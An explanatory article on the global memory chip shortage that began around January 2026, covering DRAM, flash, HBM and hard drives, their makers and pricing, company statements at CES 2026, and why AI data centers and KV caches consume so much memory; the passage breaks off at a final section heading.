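# The global memory chip shortage of January 2026 and the rise in device prices

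## What are the kinds of memory, who makes them and how are they priced?

The global memory chip shortage of January 2026 was a shortfall in the chips and drives that electronics use to hold data. Orders for AI data centers were taking up much of what the world's factories could make, and makers of phones, computers, televisions and game consoles warned of shortages and higher prices. The shortage affected DRAM, the working memory of nearly every device, as well as flash storage, high-bandwidth memory and hard drives. By early December 2026, DRAM was still scarce, while forecasters expected flash storage to move into oversupply. These products do different jobs and come from different mixes of companies, and their prices do not always move together.

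### What each kind does

Phones use two kinds of memory. Dynamic random-access memory (DRAM) holds data for open apps and is fast enough to keep up with the processor. It stores each bit as a small electric charge that leaks away in a fraction of a second, so the chip has to keep recharging it, and the data is lost when the power goes off. NAND flash keeps data without power, so phones use it to store photos, messages and the apps themselves. It is slower than DRAM and much cheaper for the same capacity. Samsung's Galaxy S25, a high-end phone from 2025, has 12 gigabytes of DRAM and between 128 and 512 gigabytes of flash.

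Flash has no moving parts. The Chinese investment analysis *被看衰的HDD，凭什么成了AI 的“数据终点站”？* (海豚研究, 2026) explains that writing data pushes electrons into a storage layer inside a tiny transistor, and reading it checks the voltage at which that transistor starts to conduct. Each cycle of erasing and writing degrades the insulation slightly, so flash eventually wears out. A solid-state drive (SSD) is a set of flash chips with a controller that manages them. Laptops have small SSDs, and data centers buy larger, more durable ones called enterprise SSDs.

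An AI server does the same two jobs on a far larger scale. In Nvidia's Vera Rubin, a cabinet-sized AI computer, each ordinary processor (CPU) comes with 1.5 terabytes of DRAM, as much as 125 of those phones have, according to 凤凰网's *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%* (2026), a Chinese news report on figures from the market research firm Counterpoint. The AI processors in the same cabinet have their own memory, called high-bandwidth memory (HBM). HBM is also DRAM, but the maker stacks the chips and mounts the stack right beside the processor so that data can move between them very fast. All other DRAM, including the DRAM in phones, PCs and ordinary servers, is called conventional DRAM.

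Data centers store data on enterprise SSDs and hard drives, which have disappeared from most laptops. A hard drive has a stack of spinning platters and a set of heads on swinging arms. The heads float a few nanometers above the surface and magnetize tiny spots up or down to record ones and zeros. To find data, the drive has to move the arm and wait for the right part of the platter to come round, which takes 5 to 15 milliseconds according to 海豚研究. A drive can make only about a hundred such jumps a second, while flash takes less than 0.1 milliseconds to respond. But hard drives offer cheap capacity, and rewriting a spot repeatedly does not wear it out.

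Data centers therefore choose where to store data by how often they need it. TrendForce's *AI Data Center Demand Revives HDD* (2026) describes the usual division as SSDs for data in frequent use and high-capacity "nearline" hard drives for backups and old records that a company must keep but seldom opens. 海豚研究 estimates that about 80% of cloud data is still on hard drives.

### Wafers, bits and generations

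Factories make DRAM and flash on wafers, thin discs of silicon about 30 centimeters across, and then cut each wafer into hundreds of chips. They must do this work in a cleanroom, a hall with filtered air, because a speck of dust can ruin a circuit. Analysts state a factory's capacity in wafers per month, but the supply of memory also depends on how many bits fit on each wafer. Makers can fit more by shrinking the circuits. Flash makers can also stack more layers of cells, which according to 海豚研究 raises the output of a wafer by about 30% a year without any new factory. Makers build hard drives on assembly lines, and every additional drive needs its own motor, heads and platters.

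Makers rate memory chips in gigabits and devices in gigabytes, and a byte is eight bits. For example, the price service DRAMeXchange follows a "DDR5 16Gb" chip with the organization "2G×8", which means it has about two billion addresses with eight bits at each. It therefore holds 16 gigabits, or 2 gigabytes. Counterpoint put the average price of DRAM in the third quarter of 2026 at $1.90 a gigabit, 凤凰网 reports. At that price, 12 gigabytes of memory for a phone would cost about $182. This is only a rough guide to what phone makers pay, because the average also includes HBM and server memory.

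DDR4 and DDR5 are successive generations of the DRAM in PCs and servers. DDR5 is faster, but the two need different sockets, so a PC maker cannot switch to whichever is easier to get without changing the circuit board. LPDDR5X is a low-power type of DRAM related to DDR5 and is used in phones, thin laptops and, more recently, some AI servers. An older generation can become scarce even when demand for it is low, because the large makers have moved their production lines to the next one.

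### The producers

Three companies dominate DRAM: Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea, and Micron of the United States. All three also make flash, as do Kioxia of Japan, SanDisk of the United States and YMTC of China. Only Seagate and Western Digital of the United States and Toshiba of Japan still make hard drives. *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (Evertiq, 2026) gives the latest DRAM market shares from TrendForce, a Taiwanese market research firm. For flash, *Q3 2026 NAND Revenue Jumps 23% to a Record* (Choi, 2026) gives Counterpoint's figures, and *D램 이어 낸드도 AI 특수…내년 생산량 절반 선점* (박, 2026) gives TrendForce's.

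| Product | Share of revenue | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRAM | Samsung 37.8%, SK Hynix 28.7%, Micron 20.6% | July–September 2026 | Evertiq |
| NAND flash | Samsung 28%, SK Hynix 19%, Kioxia 15%, YMTC 13% | July–September 2026 | Choi |
| NAND flash | Micron about 14%, SanDisk about 11% | July–September 2026 | worked out from revenues in 박 |
| Hard drives | Seagate 47%, Western Digital 42%, Toshiba 11% | 2025 | 海豚研究 |

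When the shortage began in the last quarter of 2025, the three DRAM leaders took just over 90% of revenue, with Samsung at 36.0%, SK Hynix at 32.1% and Micron at 22.4%, according to a TrendForce table in an earlier report from Evertiq (2026). By the third quarter of 2026, their combined share had fallen to 87%. Counterpoint's figures for that quarter, carried by 凤凰网, put the Chinese maker CXMT fourth with 9%. Much smaller Taiwanese firms, Nanya, Winbond and PSMC, make older types of chip and have been filling gaps that the leaders left.

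TrendForce's quarterly flash ranking covers only listed companies, so it leaves out YMTC, as the Chinese technology site IT之家's *TrendForce数据：五大上市NAND闪存制造商2026Q3相关营收环比增长25.2%* (2026) notes. Samsung's flash revenue of $28 billion was 27.9% of the total, which implies a market of about $100 billion. The five listed companies earned $86 billion of that. The remaining share of about 14% is consistent with the 13% that Choi gives for YMTC.

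A company's market share can differ depending on whether it is measured in revenue or in bits. YMTC shipped 16% of the world's flash bits in the third quarter of 2026, which put it third, but it ranked fifth by revenue because it sells little to data centers and gets lower prices. Samsung shipped 24% of the bits and earned 28% of the revenue. A similar difference in measurement may explain why sources disagree about Toshiba's share of the hard drive market. TrendForce, citing the Korean outlet The Elec, puts it at about 17% without saying what is being measured. Toshiba's drives are much smaller on average than its rivals', so its share would be higher by number of drives than by revenue. *Worldwide Hard Disk Drive Market Shares, 2025* (2026), from the market research firm IDC, shows that Toshiba lost revenue share during 2025.

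The memory industry has swung between gluts, most recently in 2022–23, and shortages, even though it has so few producers. A new memory factory takes years to build and equip, and in November 2026 Counterpoint did not expect the main new ones to start production until 2028, 凤凰网 reports. Makers tend to order factories when prices are high, so the new capacity arrives at about the same time. They keep running the factories as prices fall because the factories are already paid for.

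### Contract, spot and shop prices

Most memory is sold under contract. A phone maker or a cloud provider (a company such as Microsoft, Google or Amazon that runs very large data centers) negotiates a price with the memory maker for the coming month or quarter. A smaller amount is sold on the spot market for immediate delivery. DRAMeXchange, which belongs to TrendForce, lists the main spot traders as memory makers, device makers, distributors, brokers and the firms that assemble chips into memory modules. It updates its spot quotes three times a day, and because it runs a trading department, it can base its quotes for common chips mainly on actual deals.

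DRAMeXchange publishes contract prices less often, monthly for DRAM and flash and quarterly for phone memory and enterprise SSDs. It also publishes a street price for SSDs every two weeks.

Spot prices react to news within hours, but a jump in them is weak evidence about what Apple or Dell will pay next quarter. In July 2019 spot prices rose by 24% on average, while the contract price of a standard 8-gigabyte DDR4 module fell from $28.50 to $25.50. TrendForce's *Spot and Contract Prices Split Ways* (2019) explained that the spot market was too small to noticeably reduce suppliers' stocks of unsold memory. Large buyers knew about those stocks and bargained for lower prices. In a real shortage, both spot and contract prices rise.

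Even a contract price is an average over many deals. According to TechInsights' *Memory Pricing Report April 2026* (2026), what buyers pay varies with the timing and structure of their contracts. Some have long-term agreements, which commit volumes for a year or more and may cap the price. By the last quarter of 2026, such caps covered nearly half of the DRAM purchased, according to TrendForce figures in Evertiq. The reported price rise also depends on which products are counted. For that same quarter, TrendForce forecast a rise of 10–15% in contract prices for conventional DRAM and 15–20% for all DRAM including HBM.

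Company results also include the average selling price, which is revenue divided by bits sold. It can rise without any single product becoming more expensive. In the third quarter of 2026, SK Hynix's average flash price rose by a little over 20% on roughly flat volumes, which Choi attributes to a shift in sales toward expensive enterprise SSDs. Contract prices were also rising, but part of the increase came from this shift.

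A rise in the contract price of DRAM affects shop prices at different speeds and by different amounts, depending on the product. Suppose the contract price rises by 30% in a quarter. A laptop maker with two months of chips in its warehouse doesn't pay more at first. When it does, the laptop's price rises by a much smaller percentage, because memory is only one of many parts. A memory module sold in a shop is nearly all DRAM. Its assembler may have bought the chips on the spot market, and the shop can change the price overnight, so the module's price might rise by far more than 30%, and weeks before the laptop's does. Quarterly rises also compound. Three consecutive rises of 30% make the price 2.2 times as high as at the start, so the annual and quarterly rises reported in headlines can differ widely even when both are correct.

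### How the trackers get their numbers

Memory contracts do not trade on a public exchange, so TrendForce, Counterpoint and IDC base their estimates on surveys of buyers and sellers. DRAMeXchange says it interviews and visits device makers, contract manufacturers, spot traders, agents and distributors. It also tracks how many wafers memory makers start, how many chips each production process yields, how much stock the makers hold and what they plan to invest. Analysts then combine this information with past prices to estimate current prices and forecast future ones.

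The market shares are probably the most reliable figures. For the third quarter of 2026, TrendForce and Counterpoint agree on the shares of the three leading DRAM makers to within half a percentage point. But both firms can use the same published company accounts, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if their estimates were independent. The accounts also don't all cover the same months, since the quarter Choi uses for Micron ran from June to August, a month ahead of the other companies' quarters.

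Contract prices are harder to check because the people who answer the surveys are often the ones negotiating the prices, and a seller would rather see a large increase published than a small one. Similar doubts arose in an earlier era of the industry. In a study of DRAM prices from that time, the economist Kenneth Flamm found that estimates by the consulting firm Dataquest had become the standard source by default and even appeared in the US government's *Statistical Abstract*. After examining how Dataquest produced them, Flamm built a new price series instead.

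## What happened in January 2026, and why did memory dominate CES?

CES, the consumer electronics trade show in Las Vegas, opened on January 6, 2026, after about three months of steep rises in memory prices. By early December some kinds of memory already cost more than twice as much as in February 2025, according to TrendForce figures in Reuters' *The AI frenzy is driving a new global supply chain crisis*. The main dates up to the end of January were:

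- October 2025: DRAM makers had two to four weeks of stock left, Reuters reports, compared with 13 to 17 weeks in late 2024. OpenAI signed initial deals with Samsung and SK Hynix for memory for its Stargate data centers.
- November 1: Ark, a PC shop in Tokyo's electronics district of Akihabara, began limiting each customer to eight items in total across hard drives, SSDs and memory. Tom's Hardware's *Japanese PC shops limit SSD, HDD, and RAM purchases to prevent hoarding* describes a shop with tighter limits, which would negotiate only with people buying a whole PC.
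- November: Samsung raised its prices for server memory chips by up to 60%.
- Early December: 32 gigabytes of DDR5 cost more than 47,000 yen in Akihabara, up from about 17,000 yen in mid-October.
- Late December: Akihabara shops were rationing graphics cards with a lot of memory. In January one of them hung a curtain over its empty shelves, according to Tom's Hardware's *GPU crisis hits Japan*.
- January 5, 2026: Asus raised the prices of some of its products.
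- January 8: Samsung (2026) estimated its operating profit for the last quarter of 2025 at about 20 trillion won ($13.8 billion).
- January 16: Micron broke ground on a $100 billion production site near Syracuse, New York. Manish Bhatia, who runs its operations, said afterwards that the shortage was "really unprecedented" and had accelerated over the past quarter, as reported in Bloomberg's *Micron Says AI-Driven Memory Crunch Is ‘Unprecedented’* (2026).
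- January 29: Samsung (2026) reported its final results for the quarter, with record revenue of 93.8 trillion won and a record operating profit of 20.1 trillion won.

David McAfee, who runs the PC processor and graphics business at the chip designer AMD, attributed the abrupt price moves to a rush for DRAM after some very large supply deals became public. Buyers wanted to make sure that big customers would not run out, he said at a press roundtable at the show (Tom's Hardware, *AMD CES 2026 gaming trends press Q&A roundtable transcript*, 2026). McAfee did not name the deals, but OpenAI's October agreements fit the timing. There was also hoarding lower down the supply chain, where one DDR4 seller in Beijing told Reuters of putting aside 20,000 units in the hope of higher prices. Stockpiling temporarily worsens a shortage, even though nobody is using the extra memory.

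Samsung, a major memory maker, estimated that its operating profit in the fourth quarter of 2025 was up about 208% on a year earlier, which The Korea Times' *Samsung Electronics expects 208% growth in operating profit for Q4 2025* (2026) attributes to memory prices. In the final results, that quarter brought in 28% of Samsung's 2025 revenue but 46% of its operating profit. Its operating margin was about 21%, compared with about 10% over the first nine months. Revenue grew by only 9% from the previous quarter, so higher prices are a much likelier cause of the wider margin than higher volumes. These figures cover the whole company, including phones and televisions, so if those businesses did no better than before, the margin on memory alone must have risen by more.

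### What companies said in Las Vegas

Samsung makes memory and also needs it for its phones and televisions, and its executives at CES spoke as both supplier and user. Sangyeun Cho, who heads its US chip business, told AFP that "everybody is screaming for more supply" (The Star, *AI gobbling up memory chips essential to gadget makers*). Wonjin Lee, its head of global marketing, told Bloomberg that Samsung did not want to pass the burden on to consumers but would reach a point where it had to "consider repricing our products" (Ahn and Lee, 2026, *Samsung warns of price hikes as rising memory costs affect all*). That interview was published on January 7, a day before Samsung announced its profit estimate. Co-chief executive TM Roh had told Reuters that no company was immune (Gizmodo, *Samsung CEO Says What We Already Know About the Memory Shortage*).

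Wonjin Lee still expected 2026 to be a better year for Samsung than 2025, and Ahn and Lee point out that rivals without memory factories were in a weaker position. But owning the factories may have helped Samsung less than it appears. ChannelNews' *CES 2026* (2026) reports that Samsung's own divisions were struggling to get enough memory for Galaxy phones, and cites the research firm Omdia's figure that the price of DRAM in televisions had doubled in six months.

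Smaller companies were already changing their products. Michal Siwinski of Arteris, which supplies technology that connects the parts of a chip, told AFP that gadget makers were paying extra for memory, redesigning products or leaving features out. Siwinski's example was a robot dog that can sniff and roll over but lacks the memory to bark a serenade. Larry O'Connor, founder of Other World Computing, said that computers, drives and memory cards had already become more expensive for consumers, but that engineers were finally writing tighter code after 20 years of bloated software. Infineon has no connection to DRAM but makes chips that supply power to AI systems. Its chief executive, Jochen Hanebeck, said that customers had seen what happened with DRAM and were now asking about Infineon's capacity.

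Concern about memory was more apparent in private meetings than on the show floor. The analyst Avi Greengart told AFP that companies on the floor were making "the usual claims that our thing is the best". In private suites, device makers, retailers and parts suppliers told Greengart that they would modify products to keep prices near what consumers expect. Phison (2026), a flash controller maker that exhibited at CES, also recalls that worries about DRAM were a main subject of discussion, alongside AI, at the show, which had more than 148,000 attendees.

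The timing of CES probably explains much of the attention to memory. Companies use the show to present the products they will sell that year, and many negotiate memory prices by the quarter. So in the first week of January, they had to price new laptops and phones without knowing what memory would cost by the spring, and TrendForce was forecasting another sharp rise. Many of the new products also needed more memory than the ones they replaced because of their AI features. Microsoft, for example, requires at least 16 gigabytes in a Copilot Plus PC.

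PC makers said little in public. Engadget's *CES 2026 proved the PC industry is hosed this year* (2026) reports that every PC maker its writer asked before the show, including Dell and Acer, declined to comment on memory. Some also seem to have held back their prices, though the evidence is thin. AllMind's *PC prices were a mystery at CES 2026* (2026), an automated summary of a news article, describes manufacturers as reluctant to publish prices. Besides memory, it cites a fall of about 9% in the dollar during 2025 and a pending US Supreme Court ruling on tariffs as reasons.

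### Which prices had gone up?

Asus raised prices. It told its partners in a letter that increases on "select product portfolios" would take effect on January 5, and blamed the cost of memory, according to Tom's Guide's *Asus confirms price hikes just days ahead of CES 2026*. It did not specify the products or the amounts.

Most other companies had only warned of increases. *The PC market braces for an AI-driven storm* (Warren, 2026) reports that HP said it would have to charge more and offer PCs with less memory later in the year. HP and Lenovo had stockpiled memory, which gave them some time, though HP expected rising costs to reduce its PC margins by May. The phone maker Xiaomi told Reuters it would raise prices and sell more premium models. Francis Wong, the marketing chief of Realme India, thought its phone prices might have to rise 20% to 30% by June.

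Graphics cards became more expensive without any announcement. Nvidia's RTX 5090 sold for close to its official price of $1,999 in September 2025. By early January, Warren reports, it was hard to find one for under $3,000, and the online retailer Newegg listed several well above $4,000. When asked about rumors of a $5,000 card, an Nvidia spokesperson pointed out that Best Buy still listed Nvidia's own version at $1,999. But that version was constantly out of stock.

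Dell's new XPS 14 laptop became the best-known price rise at the show, but it is a poor example because the version sold at launch was not the basic model. It went on sale at $2,050, 21% more than the previous year's starting price of $1,699. Dell had first told Engadget that the new model would start at $1,650, and Warren reports that Dell changed the launch prices only hours before the announcement. In its launch announcement, *This is XPS Now* (2026), Dell said that only "limited configurations" would be available at first and that versions "well under $2000" would follow in February.

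They did follow, and the cheapest XPS 14 then cost $1,599.99, about $100 less than the previous year's starting price, according to Tom's Hardware's *Dell XPS 14 (2026) review* (2026). The reviewer still saw a clear effect of the memory shortage and judged the new laptops more expensive than similar past models. The starting price can fall even when similar laptops become more expensive, because it depends on which processor, screen and amount of memory Dell puts in the cheapest version. The charge for extra memory is easier to interpret. Going from 32 to 64 gigabytes added $400, or $12.50 a gigabyte, and buyers could not add cheaper memory themselves because Dell solders it to the circuit board.

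### AMD's advice to keep old memory

McAfee suggested that gamers replace the processor and keep everything else. AMD's older desktop platform, AM4, uses DDR4 memory, and the current one, AM5, requires DDR5. Moving from AM4 to AM5 therefore means buying a new processor, motherboard and memory. But AM4 has been around long enough that someone with an early Ryzen processor, such as the popular Ryzen 5 2600, can fit a much faster one from the 5000 series into the same motherboard and keep the same memory.

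Some customers were already doing this. Retailers told AMD that more people were buying a processor without a motherboard, and AMD saw a small shift back toward AM4 in December. McAfee estimated that AM4 still accounted for 30–40% of AMD's sales. AM4 was far less common in North America, where more than 80–90% of the market had moved to AM5. AMD was also working to bring back discontinued products. According to Club386's *AMD is ‘definitely looking’ at AM4 products* (2026), these might include fast AM4 processors such as the 5800X3D, which was rising in price on eBay.

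The saving depends on already having the memory. Someone building a PC from scratch could choose AM4 because DDR4 was cheaper than DDR5, but DDR4 prices had also risen, and its future supply was doubtful. Micron had told customers in June 2025 that it would stop shipping DDR4 within six to nine months. Samsung had also planned to stop but then decided to extend production, two sources told Reuters. The advice doesn't help with phones or most thin laptops, because their owners can't replace the processor or memory. A new graphics card doesn't avoid the problem, because it comes with its own DRAM.

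McAfee had two more suggestions for people who did need to buy memory. Owners of AMD's X3D processors can buy a slower, cheaper kit, though they need just as many gigabytes. These processors have a large cache (very fast memory on the chip itself), so they lose little speed in games when the main memory is slow. McAfee also mentioned PCs that use one memory channel instead of the usual two, which can mean buying a single module. Many popular games run almost as well that way, but McAfee did not recommend it to everyone.

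AMD sells processors, so it had an interest in telling customers to buy one even if they could not afford a new PC. But the technical argument is sound, and AMD kept making it. Wccftech's *AMD brings new Zen architectures, products to AM5 through 2029* reports that in June 2026, with memory prices at their highest, McAfee was still explaining why AM4 and AM5 remained relevant.

### Phison's use of flash in place of DRAM

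Phison's answer was for people who want to run AI models on their own computers. A PC normally has to hold a whole language model in memory to run it, and a large model needs far more DRAM than most laptops have. Phison's aiDAPTIV+ combines a special SSD with software that moves some of the model's data to flash. Phison had previously aimed it at businesses. At CES it showed a version that also works with integrated graphics, which share the PC's main memory, according to its press release in StorageNewsletter's *CES 2026* (2026).

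Tom's Hardware's *Phison demos 10X faster AI inference on consumer PCs* (2026) describes two ways that aiDAPTIV+ saves memory. One applies to large "mixture of experts" models, which use only a fraction of their parameters (the numbers learned in training) for each word they produce. aiDAPTIV+ leaves the inactive parameters on the SSD. Phison says a model with 120 billion parameters can then run in 32 gigabytes of DRAM instead of the usual 96 or so, and Acer ran a model of that size on a 32-gigabyte laptop. At the price Dell charged for extra memory in February, the 64 gigabytes saved would cost $800.

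The other saving concerns the KV cache, the stored intermediate results that let a language model continue a text without recomputing all of it. In a long conversation, the cache outgrows the available memory. The computer normally discards the oldest entries then, and has to recalculate them if they are needed again. aiDAPTIV+ instead writes them to flash and reads them back. Jarred Walton, a Phison employee, said in the comments under the article that the wait for the first word of a reply fell from about 40 seconds to 9 on one small AI computer, and from about 36 seconds to 6 on another. These are Phison's own measurements of the best case, in which the cached results are already on the drive.

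Flash is much too slow to replace DRAM altogether. Walton put the speed of a fast SSD at 7 to 10 gigabytes a second. The HBM in Nvidia's Vera Rubin supplies each AI processor with about 22 terabytes a second, more than 2,000 times as much. The parameters in use at any moment therefore have to stay in DRAM, and aiDAPTIV+ doesn't help when a browser and a video game use up a laptop's memory.

It also uses up flash, which was running short too. This matters most for fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a user's own data, because aiDAPTIV+ then writes to the drive almost constantly. Walton measured up to 11 terabytes of writes an hour in one test. At that rate, a 2-terabyte consumer SSD rated for about 1,200 terabytes of writes could wear out within a week. Phison makes its fine-tuning drives last longer by storing one bit in each cell instead of the usual three and by keeping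 a large reserve of spare cells, so a drive with 320 gigabytes of usable space contains 2 terabytes of flash.

### The AI computers at the same show

While PC makers were looking for ways to use less memory, Nvidia and AMD presented AI computers that each use tens of terabytes of it. A single cabinet of Nvidia's Vera Rubin has 54 terabytes of LPDDR5X, or 1.5 terabytes for each ordinary processor, and its AI processors have another 20.7 terabytes of HBM, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES*. The LPDDR5X alone would be enough for about 3,400 of the cheapest XPS 14 laptops, which have 16 gigabytes each. AMD advised gamers at the show to keep their old DDR4, but it also announced Helios, its equivalent of Vera Rubin, which Engadget reports has up to 31 terabytes of memory across its 72 AI processors.

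Nvidia also announced a KV cache storage system that lets AI servers share and reuse these results. It applies the same basic idea as Phison's product at data center scale.

Customers could not yet buy Vera Rubin in January. Nvidia said its Rubin chips were in "full production", but CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026) reports that partners would not have products until the second half of the year. The autumn price rises therefore came mostly from demand for earlier AI systems and from buyers securing supplies in advance. During 2026, factories would also have to make memory for the new cabinets.

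## Why do AI data centers need so much memory?

An AI computer such as Nvidia's Vera Rubin needs tens of terabytes of DRAM mainly because it has to hold a whole language model in memory, along with stored results for every conversation in progress. It also has to reread much of this data for each new word it produces.

### Weights and the KV cache

GLM-4.5, a language model that the Chinese company Zhipu AI released for anyone to download, has 355 billion parameters, according to its technical report, *GLM-4.5* (2025). At two bytes each, they take up 710 gigabytes. GLM-4.5 is a mixture-of-experts model, so it uses only 32 billion parameters for any one word, but the selection changes from word to word, so a fast service keeps all of them in memory. Many users can share one copy because the parameters stay fixed once training ends.

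The model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It produces one token at a time, and each new token depends on all the earlier ones through a calculation called attention. In each layer, every token has a "key" and a "value", both lists of numbers. The computer compares the newest token's "query", a third list, with every earlier key. The better a token's key matches, the more its value contributes to the result. The keys and values of earlier tokens don't change, so the computer stores them in the KV (key-value) cache instead of recalculating them.

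The size of the cache follows from the design of the model, as Singh (2026), in *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall*, sets out:

KV cache in bytes = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × bytes per number × tokens

The 2 is there because each token has both a key and a value. Heads are attention calculations that run in parallel within a layer, and the head dimension is the length of each key or value.

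GLM-4.5 has 92 layers, 8 key-value heads and a head dimension of 128. At two bytes per number, each token takes 2 × 92 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 376,832 bytes of cache. Zhipu trained the model on texts of up to 131,072 tokens, or roughly 100,000 English words. One user with a text that long needs 49.4 gigabytes of cache, which is about the DRAM of four high-end phones but small compared with the weights. A thousand such users need 49.4 terabytes, 70 times the size of the weights and more than twice the HBM in a Vera Rubin cabinet.

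Most people don't submit a whole book. If the thousand users have texts of 8,000 tokens each, they need about 3 terabytes. Users whose conversations begin with the same instructions can also share that part of the cache. Servers used to reserve space for each text in advance, which left 60–80% of the cache memory unused in measurements that Singh cites. Newer software allocates space in small blocks and wastes less than 4%.

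### Why HBM is worth its price

An AI processor can process all the tokens in a user's prompt at once, which keeps its arithmetic circuits busy. It has to generate the answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the one before. To produce one token for one user, the processor fetches every active weight from memory and uses each for just one multiplication and one addition.

Singh calculates the effect on Nvidia's H100, an older AI processor with 80 gigabytes of HBM. With two-byte weights, the chip does one arithmetic operation for each byte it fetches. It could do about 295 in that time, so its arithmetic circuits are idle more than 99% of the time. *FengHuang* (2025) reports a similar imbalance for the Qwen3 model, which needs roughly 100 times as many bytes per calculation when it writes an answer as when it processes the prompt.

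Memory speed therefore limits how fast an answer can appear. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) gives approximate speeds for different kinds of memory. The table shows the estimated limit at these speeds for GLM-4.5, which uses 64 gigabytes of its weights for each token. Each row assumes just enough memory to hold all 710 gigabytes of the model's weights.

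| Memory | Amount needed | Combined reading speed | Maximum speed for one user |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM4 | 15 stacks of 48 GB | 24.6 TB/s | 380 tokens a second |
| LPDDR5 | 45 modules of 16 GB | 2.3 TB/s | 36 tokens a second |
| DDR5 | 12 modules of 64 GB | 0.6 TB/s | 10 tokens a second |
| Flash | 1 card of 4 TB | 0.004 TB/s | 1 token every 16 seconds |

Real systems are slower, because they also have to read the cache, and because the active weights are never spread perfectly evenly. But the differences still matter. A reasoning model, which writes out its intermediate steps before answering, might produce 20,000 tokens for a hard question. Generating them would take under a minute with HBM4 and more than half an hour with DDR5.

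Operators can use the processor more efficiently by serving many people at once, because it then fetches each weight once and applies it to everyone's next token. Singh calculates that an H100 would need about 295 simultaneous users to keep its arithmetic circuits fully busy. But users can't share a cache this way, because each has a different one and the processor has to read all of it for every token. Meta's Llama 3 70B has 140 gigabytes of weights, and its cache for a text of 128,000 tokens is 42 gigabytes. With four users with texts that long, the processor reads more cache than weights. All the caches also have to fit in HBM at once, so serving more people simultaneously takes more memory capacity as well as faster memory.

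AI companies buy HBM despite its high price because cheaper memory would leave their very expensive processors waiting even longer for data. From 2012 to 2022, the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's processors rose 80-fold, while their memory speed rose only 17-fold. Ma and Patterson estimate that HBM's price per gigabyte rose 35% between 2023 and 2025, while that of DDR4, an ordinary type of memory, fell 46% between 2022 and 2025, before the shortage. HBM also takes up more of a wafer for each bit, which reduces the supply of other DRAM.

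SRAM, a kind of memory that sits on the processor chip itself, is even faster than HBM but takes up too much space to replace it. The Groq 3, a chip that Nvidia offers alongside Vera Rubin for quick responses, has roughly 500 megabytes of SRAM, according to Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD*. Storing just the weights of GLM-4.5 would take about 1,400 of these chips.

### How demand spread beyond HBM

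Nvidia's product page still lists the memory capacities that the company announced in January for Vera Rubin's 72 AI processors and 36 ordinary ones (20.7 terabytes of HBM and up to 54 of LPDDR5X). But the page now gives the HBM a lower combined speed, 1,400 terabytes a second, compared with the 1,600 that CRN Asia reported at CES.

The two kinds of memory add up to 74.7 terabytes per cabinet, as much as about 6,200 phones with 12 gigabytes each. A large data center has hundreds of these cabinets. Nvidia is working with the Japanese company Noetra on a data center with 27,500 AI processors and 13,750 ordinary ones. If each processor has the full amount of memory, the data center would have 28.5 petabytes, as much as 2.4 million phones.

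Almost three-quarters of the memory in the cabinet is LPDDR5X, the same type used in phones. CRN Asia reports that Vera Rubin has 2.5 times as much LPDDR5X as the previous generation, Blackwell, but only 50% more HBM.

One reason is that more people use AI models as agents. While a chatbot answers one question at a time, an agent works through a task in many steps, running programs and reading their output, which all adds to the text in its cache. Nvidia, which sells AI hardware, says that agents use up to 15 times as many tokens as traditional AI applications. Ma and Patterson, who work at Google, also name longer texts and reasoning among the trends that increase the need for memory.

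An agent often has to wait, for instance while tests run on a program it has written. If its cache stays in HBM, it takes up space that other users need. If the computer deletes the cache, it has to process the whole text again afterwards. For a text of 131,072 tokens in GLM-4.5, reprocessing it would take one of Vera Rubin's AI processors at least 2 seconds at its full 16-bit speed. The LPDDR5X beside an ordinary processor can supply 1.2 terabytes a second, according to Tom's Hardware, so it could return the 49.4-gigabyte cache in about 0.04 seconds. It therefore makes sense to move the cache to LPDDR5X, or to flash for longer waits.

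The ordinary processors also schedule jobs, move caches around and run the software that controls agents, according to Tom's Hardware. A browser or a compiler needs DRAM when an agent uses it, just as it does on a laptop. Nvidia uses LPDDR with these processors, which saves electricity because LPDDR delivers about four times as much data per watt as DDR5, by Ma and Patterson's figures. But many other servers use DDR5, and they can run an agent's tools too.

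The demand went well beyond HBM. SK Hynix attributed its record results for the first quarter of 2026 to HBM, high-capacity DRAM modules for servers and enterprise SSDs (Financial News, 2026). Engineers are also looking for ways to use server DRAM for the model itself. *BOOST* (2026), for example, proposes that an AI processor read from HBM and the server's main memory at the same time.

### Could better software reduce the demand?

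Software can reduce almost every term in the formula for the cache, and model developers have been doing so for years. GLM-4.5, for example, has 96 attention heads, but each group of 12 shares one set of keys and values, so only 8 sets count in the formula. Without sharing, the cache for one long text would be 593 gigabytes instead of 49.4.

Other models store less in each layer or store it in fewer layers. According to *BOOST*, DeepSeek's R1 keeps a compressed version of the keys and values and needs 1 gigabyte for about 32,000 tokens, while GLM-4.5 needs 12 gigabytes for the same number. *Minima-KV* (2026) explains that only 16 of the 64 layers in Qwen3.6-27B have a cache that grows with the text. The other 48 keep a fixed-size summary.

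DeepSeek has shrunk the cache the most. Its V4.1-Flash model shares the cache between layers and stores most of it in 4 bits per number. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) reports that the part that grows with the text takes 890 bytes per token, 437 times less than in the company's first model. At that rate, the thousand users with book-length texts would need about 0.12 terabytes instead of 49.4.

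Savings like these would have made the cache a minor use of memory, but developers have used part of them to support longer texts and larger models. Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* estimates that Zhipu's GLM-5.4, from November 2026, needs about a quarter as much cache per token as GLM-4.5. But GLM-5.4 accepts texts of a million tokens, so the cache for a text of maximum length has almost doubled, to about 95 gigabytes. The number of parameters has more than doubled, to about 750 billion.

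V4.1-Flash's cache is a counterexample, because it takes up less than a gigabyte of HBM even at a million tokens. But the model too is considerably larger than the one it replaced, V4-Flash. The V4 generation had already cut the cache for a million tokens to about 2% of that of a common design, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). Still, DeepSeek wrote in September that large caches were straining HBM and SSD capacity, and blamed the spread of agents that work on long tasks.

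### TurboQuant and the fall in memory shares

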